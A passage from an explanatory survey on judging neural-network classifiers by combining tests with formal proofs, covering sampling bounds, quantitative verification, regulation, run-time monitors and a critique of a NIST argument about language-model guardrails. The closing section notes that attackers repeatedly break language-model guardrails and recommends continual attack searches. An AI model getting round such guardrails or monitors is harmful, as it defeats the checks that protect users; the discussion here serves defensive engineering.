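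Murray developed the proofs with help from Claude Code and ChatGPT and checked them with Rocq, a program for checking mathematical proofs. Rocq confirms that the theorems follow from the definitions and assumptions, but a person still has to judge whether these describe the intended network, so Murray audited them. The experiments used a separate certifier, about 2,000 lines of Python, that nobody has formally verified. With rounding ignored, its results for the three image classifiers exactly matched those of Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier. Murray leaves a verified version of the Python program for future work.

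## How can tests and proofs be combined to judge a classifier fit for use?

A proof can rule out failures in part of the input space, and tests can estimate an upper limit on how often failures occur in the rest. Together they can support a much stronger claim than either can alone, provided both concern the same kind of failure.

### Sampling only where the proof stops

Suppose a verifier has proved that a classifier never fails outside some region R. Let w be the probability that an input met in use falls in R, and p_R the probability that the classifier fails on such an input. The overall failure rate is then

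p = w · p_R.

If w = 0.001, the classifier's failure rate p is at most one in a thousand, even if it fails on every input in R. If testers draw 3,000 random inputs from R and find no failure, the rule of three gives p_R ≤ 0.001 with 95% confidence, so p is at most one in a million with the same confidence. Without the proof, testers would need about three million failure-free tests to support that claim.

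The two-ReLU network with c = 1.99 fails on a strip covering 0.25% of its square. Branch and bound can prove that the margin is at least 0.01 wherever x₁ ≤ 0.98, which leaves 1% of the square unproven. The failing strip fills a quarter of that region, so 11 random tests there have a better than 95% chance of hitting it. Testing the whole square takes about 1,200 random tests to reach a 95% chance.

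In their September 2026 paper, Ray and Thakkar build on this idea. They calculate how many failure-free tests would show, with 95% confidence, that a failure rate is below one in a billion:

| Probability w of the unproved region | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (no proof) | 3 billion |
| 0.001 | 3 million |
| 0.000001 | 3,000 |
| One in a billion or less | None |

The tool DiSE works on ordinary programs with whole-number inputs, not on neural networks. At each step it either tries to prove something about a region or runs the program on samples from it, whichever has the larger expected gain for the computing time. In one experiment, the task was to decide whether the frequency of a rare event was above or below a limit very close to the true value. DiSE needed about 520 runs, while plain sampling had not settled the question after 200,000. Adding proofs doesn't always help,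 though. On 126 standard test programs, DiSE did better than plain sampling on 64 and worse on 62.

Testers can run fewer tests only if they can draw inputs directly from R. If they have to sample ordinary inputs until one falls in R, they need about a thousand for each one they find, and the total number of inputs is as large as before. They still avoid most of the labelling, because inputs in the proved region need no label.

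Ray and Thakkar also assume that the distribution of inputs is known exactly. If inputs from R are ten times as common in use as the testers believed, the failure rate can be ten times the calculated limit. The proof still holds after a distribution shift, but both w and p_R can change. Developers can at least monitor w without labels by counting how many recent inputs fall in R.

The method currently achieves almost nothing for image classifiers, because new photographs practically never fall within the proved neighbourhoods, so w is close to 1. It suits systems with few inputs and a rule that applies over a wide range, such as the collision-avoidance networks.

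### Measuring the share of failing inputs

Ordinary verification asks whether any input violates a property. Quantitative verification asks how many do. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, built a tool for this called NPAQ. It works in three steps:

1. Translate the network and the property into a logical formula, so that each solution corresponds to one input of the kind to be counted.
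2. Divide the solutions at random into many groups of roughly equal size.
3. Count the solutions in one group with a solver and multiply by the number of groups.

The estimated count is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses ε and δ. The relative precision is the same for very rare failures, which random tests would almost never find. Exact counting is much harder, in general at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT formula.

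Baluta and colleagues used NPAQ to run 1,056 queries on 84 small networks, with up to 51,410 parameters and weights of only +1 or −1. It completed 97.1% of the queries within 24 hours each. NPAQ counted more adversarial examples for networks trained with two kinds of adversarial training than for networks trained without it. However, NPAQ gives every possible input equal weight, so its counts do not measure how often a network would fail in use.

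In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) weight the inputs by a Gaussian distribution. They divide the input space into boxes, use CROWN to prove that a box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and calculate each box's probability directly from the Gaussian. The probability of safe behaviour is at least the total for the safe boxes and at most 1 minus the total for the unsafe ones. The program keeps splitting the most probable undecided boxes, using samples near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs to decide where to cut.

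The method left between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability undecided on nine collision-avoidance networks. For one network, it proved that the chance of safe behaviour was between 92.3% and 97.2%, so an input drawn from the chosen distribution has at least a 2.8% chance of violating the property. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs instead of five, the method left between 8% and 65% undecided.

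Sampling could narrow these gaps, because the undecided boxes form a region R of known probability. For the network with 1.5% undecided, the verifier found no unsafe boxes. If 200 random tests in the undecided region also found no failures, the failure rate would be below about 0.023% with 95% confidence. Testing alone would need about 13,000 inputs to reach the same bound.

### Confidence that there are no faults

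A proof can also strengthen a safety claim when nobody is sure that the proof itself is right. Reliability engineers distinguish a program's failure rate from its probability of perfection, which is the probability that it contains no relevant fault and so will never fail. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults*, relate both to the chance of surviving T runs without a failure:

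P(survival) = P_perf + (1 − P_perf) · (1 − θ)ᵀ.

Here P_perf is the probability of perfection and θ is the failure rate per run if the program has a fault. As T grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays the same.

One of their examples is a flight-critical system on 400 airliners that each make 300 flights a year for 30 years, or 3.6 million flights. If the failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per flight, the fleet has only a 70% chance of never having a failure, and establishing even that rate would take 30 million failure-free test flights. If assessors instead have good grounds to be 90% sure that the system has no dangerous fault, the chance of no failures is at least 90% for any number of flights.

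Confidence that a program is perfect doesn't indicate how bad the program is if the assessors are wrong. Bertolino and Strigini recall that the Space Shuttle's software was first delivered with a fault that disturbed more than 1% of start-ups. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a fault that was certain to cause the loss of the mission, though a single realistic test would have exposed it.

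Tests also become more informative when assessors start with some confidence in perfection. For an observer with no opinion about the failure rate, 1,000 failure-free hours give only an even chance of another 1,000. Suppose instead that the observer was 90% sure from the start that the system was perfect, and let q be the probability that a faulty version would survive the first 1,000 hours. The chance of another 1,000 is then

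(0.9 + 0.1q²) / (0.9 + 0.1q).

The lowest value of this expression is 97.4%, at q ≈ 0.49, so the chance is at least 97% whatever the failure rate of a faulty version. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes experiments to check a theory of certification based on this reasoning. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst cases for collections of starting beliefs.

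The developer of a classifier that gets 4% of its test images wrong may still claim that it is perfect in a narrower respect, such as never advising "clear of conflict" when an intruder is approaching head-on. If a verifier proves this, the remaining doubts are whether the specification is right, whether the verifier has bugs, and whether rounding in the deployed program invalidates the proof. Bertolino and Strigini wanted statistics on how often formal proofs had missed faults, and complained that nobody collected them. The verification competition now provides a rough substitute. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 instances and received one penalty, although the organisers could only penalise errors they knew about.

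### What regulators and standards accept

Official guidance on learned components relies mainly on tests. The next table covers guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the international standards on neural network robustness, and the EU's AI Act.

| Guidance | Test results | Formal proofs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | Required, on data independent of training | Under study as a way to meet the requirements | Guidance papers in use, detailed specifications proposed in 2025 |
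| FAA | Accepted in individual projects | Decided case by case | Roadmap from 2024, no general rules for learned components |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Described in part 1 | Described in part 1, with a method in part 2 | Part 1 published in 2021, part 2 in 2023 |
| EU AI Act | Required for high-risk systems | Not mentioned | In force since 2024, with the duties for high-risk systems phased in later |

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare the two aviation agencies from the industry's perspective. EASA began with general guidance. Developers must measure performance on independent data that reflect operating conditions, give numerical bounds on how well the results generalise, and show that the network has not degraded in the conversion from the training computer to the aircraft. EASA is also exploring formal methods and run-time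 monitors as further ways to comply.

For now, EASA excludes learned components from levels A and B, the two most critical software levels in aviation, because of limited experience and a lack of accepted methods. This cutoff also fits what testing can show. Rushby (2013), in *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software*, associates levels A and B with failure rates of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ per hour, and levels C and D with 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. By the rule of three, demonstrating these rates would take about 3,000 failure-free hours of testing for level D, 300,000 for level C and 30 million for level B.

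The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Collins Aerospace, for example, proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It chose this function because a wrong recommendation has minor consequences and the pilot makes the decision. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The FAA then agreed on a way to show compliance for this function. For now, the FAA is considering only networks that stop learning before they enter service.

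SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for both sides of the Atlantic. They aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

ISO/IEC 24029 covers proofs most fully. Part 1, an overview, divides methods for assessing robustness into statistical, formal and empirical ones. Part 2 explains how to use formal methods, including for stability, a property close to local robustness. The series does not prescribe how robust a particular product must be, so a developer who follows it still has to choose the region and the share of inputs that must be proved robust.

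Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against adversarial examples. Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have set beforehand. A proof could support a claim of robustness, but the Act does not require one, and a proof does not replace the tests. These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

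EASA has proposed detailed specifications for aviation in response to this part of the Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the consultation was to last three months and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to bring the framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

### An attempt at a verified navigation network

Even a developer who wants a proof may not get one. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) built a small robot car that follows a road made of Lego plates. They took 385 pictures and trained a network to find the centre of the track. To make verification easier, they shrank the pictures to 112 by 112 grey pixels and kept the network to about 234,000 parameters. They wanted to prove that small changes to a picture could move the predicted centre only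 slightly.

They trained one version normally and another with an added penalty for violating this rule. The second version satisfied the rule far more often under attack, but the penalty does not guarantee that it always will, so they turned to verifiers. α,β-CROWN needed modification to handle a network that outputs coordinates. They tried four other verifiers through a common interface. Two did not support the network's operations, one stopped with an error, and the fourth was inconclusive.

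A sixth tool, NNV, did produce bounds. For changes of up to 0.001 in the normalised pixel values, it placed the horizontal position of the centre between 9 and 107 in a picture 112 pixels wide. For changes of up to 0.01, the bounds covered the entire picture. The bounds for the specially trained version were no better. Bukhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was sensitive to small changes, but a crude calculation can also produce loose bounds.

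Verifiers have improved since 2024, and the 2026 competition included several networks with numerical outputs. But Bukhari and colleagues' advice to consider verification when choosing a network's design still makes sense. Many tools could not handle their network's max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest of several neighbouring values, or its curved output function, tanh.

### Monitors with a simple fallback

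A developer who can't verify a network may be able to verify a simpler program, called a run-time monitor, that checks each of the network's inputs or outputs while the system is running. If something looks wrong, the monitor triggers a fallback, such as stopping a vehicle or asking a person.

For example, Kumar's earthquake classifier broke the rule that it must not predict spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 metres. A monitor with two lines of code could enforce this rule by changing the answer to "no spreading" for every such site. Anyone could verify those lines by reading them, and the 100 trees would not need retraining. The rule that stronger shaking must not lower the predicted risk is harder to enforce this way, because it compares two inputs and the monitor receives one at a time.

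Rushby explains how to calculate the benefit of a backup. It is tempting to multiply the failure rates of the main system and the backup, but an input that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. If the backup is simple enough to be perfect, there is a safe alternative:

P(both fail) ≤ P(main system fails) × P(backup is imperfect).

The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the backup is perfect does not depend on the input. If tests show that a classifier makes a dangerous error on at most one input in a thousand, and assessors are 99% sure that the backup is perfect, the chance that both fail on an input is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. Tests supply the first factor, and proofs can support the second. Rushby applies a variant of the formula to aircraft in which a simple monitor can shut down the main system, and adds a term for faults in any parts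 the two share.

If an attacker can make the classifier fail at will, the first factor becomes 1. All the protection then depends on the monitor.

A monitor can fail to intervene when it is needed. In 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 stopped because some tanks were almost out of fuel. The control system had rated a faulty computer as the healthiest and left it in control, so the backups never took over. A monitor can also intervene when it shouldn't. Rushby's example is an Airbus A300 whose flight displays restarted in 1997 while the crew were recovering from a spin.

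For image classifiers, it is hard to find something simple for a monitor to check. A monitor could run a verifier on each picture and use the fallback whenever the verifier fails to certify the prediction. With the standard CIFAR-10 network trained for changes of up to 2/255, the monitor would use the fallback for between 17.5% and 34% of the test pictures, even if the verifier could spend up to 1,000 seconds on each. It would also accept wrong predictions that stay the same under such changes.

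### Can a fixed set of safeguards ever be enough?

Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can protect a language model against every harmful prompt. Guardrails are the filters and rules meant to block forbidden requests. NIST, where Vassilev works, announced the result in June 2026 as a mathematical proof that developers should monitor and update their systems continuously.

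The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unprovable. It runs as follows:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text.
2. Only finitely many computer programs have a length of at most n, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts x, it is therefore true that every program that outputs x is longer than n.
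3. Suppose a checker could prove this statement for some x. A short program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such an x, and output it.
4. For large n, this search program is itself shorter than n, which contradicts the statement that the checker proved. So the checker can never prove it for any x.

The unprovable truth is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, and a filter does not need information about program lengths to detect whether the prompt is harmful. If a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb", there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so all four steps apply, yet a one-line filter blocks them all. The theorem therefore does not show that some forbidden prompt must get past every filter.

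Vassilev's second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. These systems have finitely many possible prompts, so a filter could in principle contain a complete list of the forbidden ones, although no computer could store that list.

The argument also does not apply to a fixed classifier on a bounded set of inputs. For a ReLU network and a specification made of linear conditions, verification is decidable, so a computer can settle every case given enough time and memory. Large networks may take far too long to verify, but not because of Gödel's theorem.

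The practical advice is still sound for language models. Nobody has an exact definition of a harmful prompt, people can phrase the same request in countless ways, and attackers have repeatedly broken defences that their designers had tested. NIST recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails against those they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev aims to make a successful attack cost more than attackers can afford.

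Another reason to monitor a classifier with a proved property is that its inputs may drift towards the region that the proof does not cover. If developers update the network in response, they must rerun the verifier and the tests.
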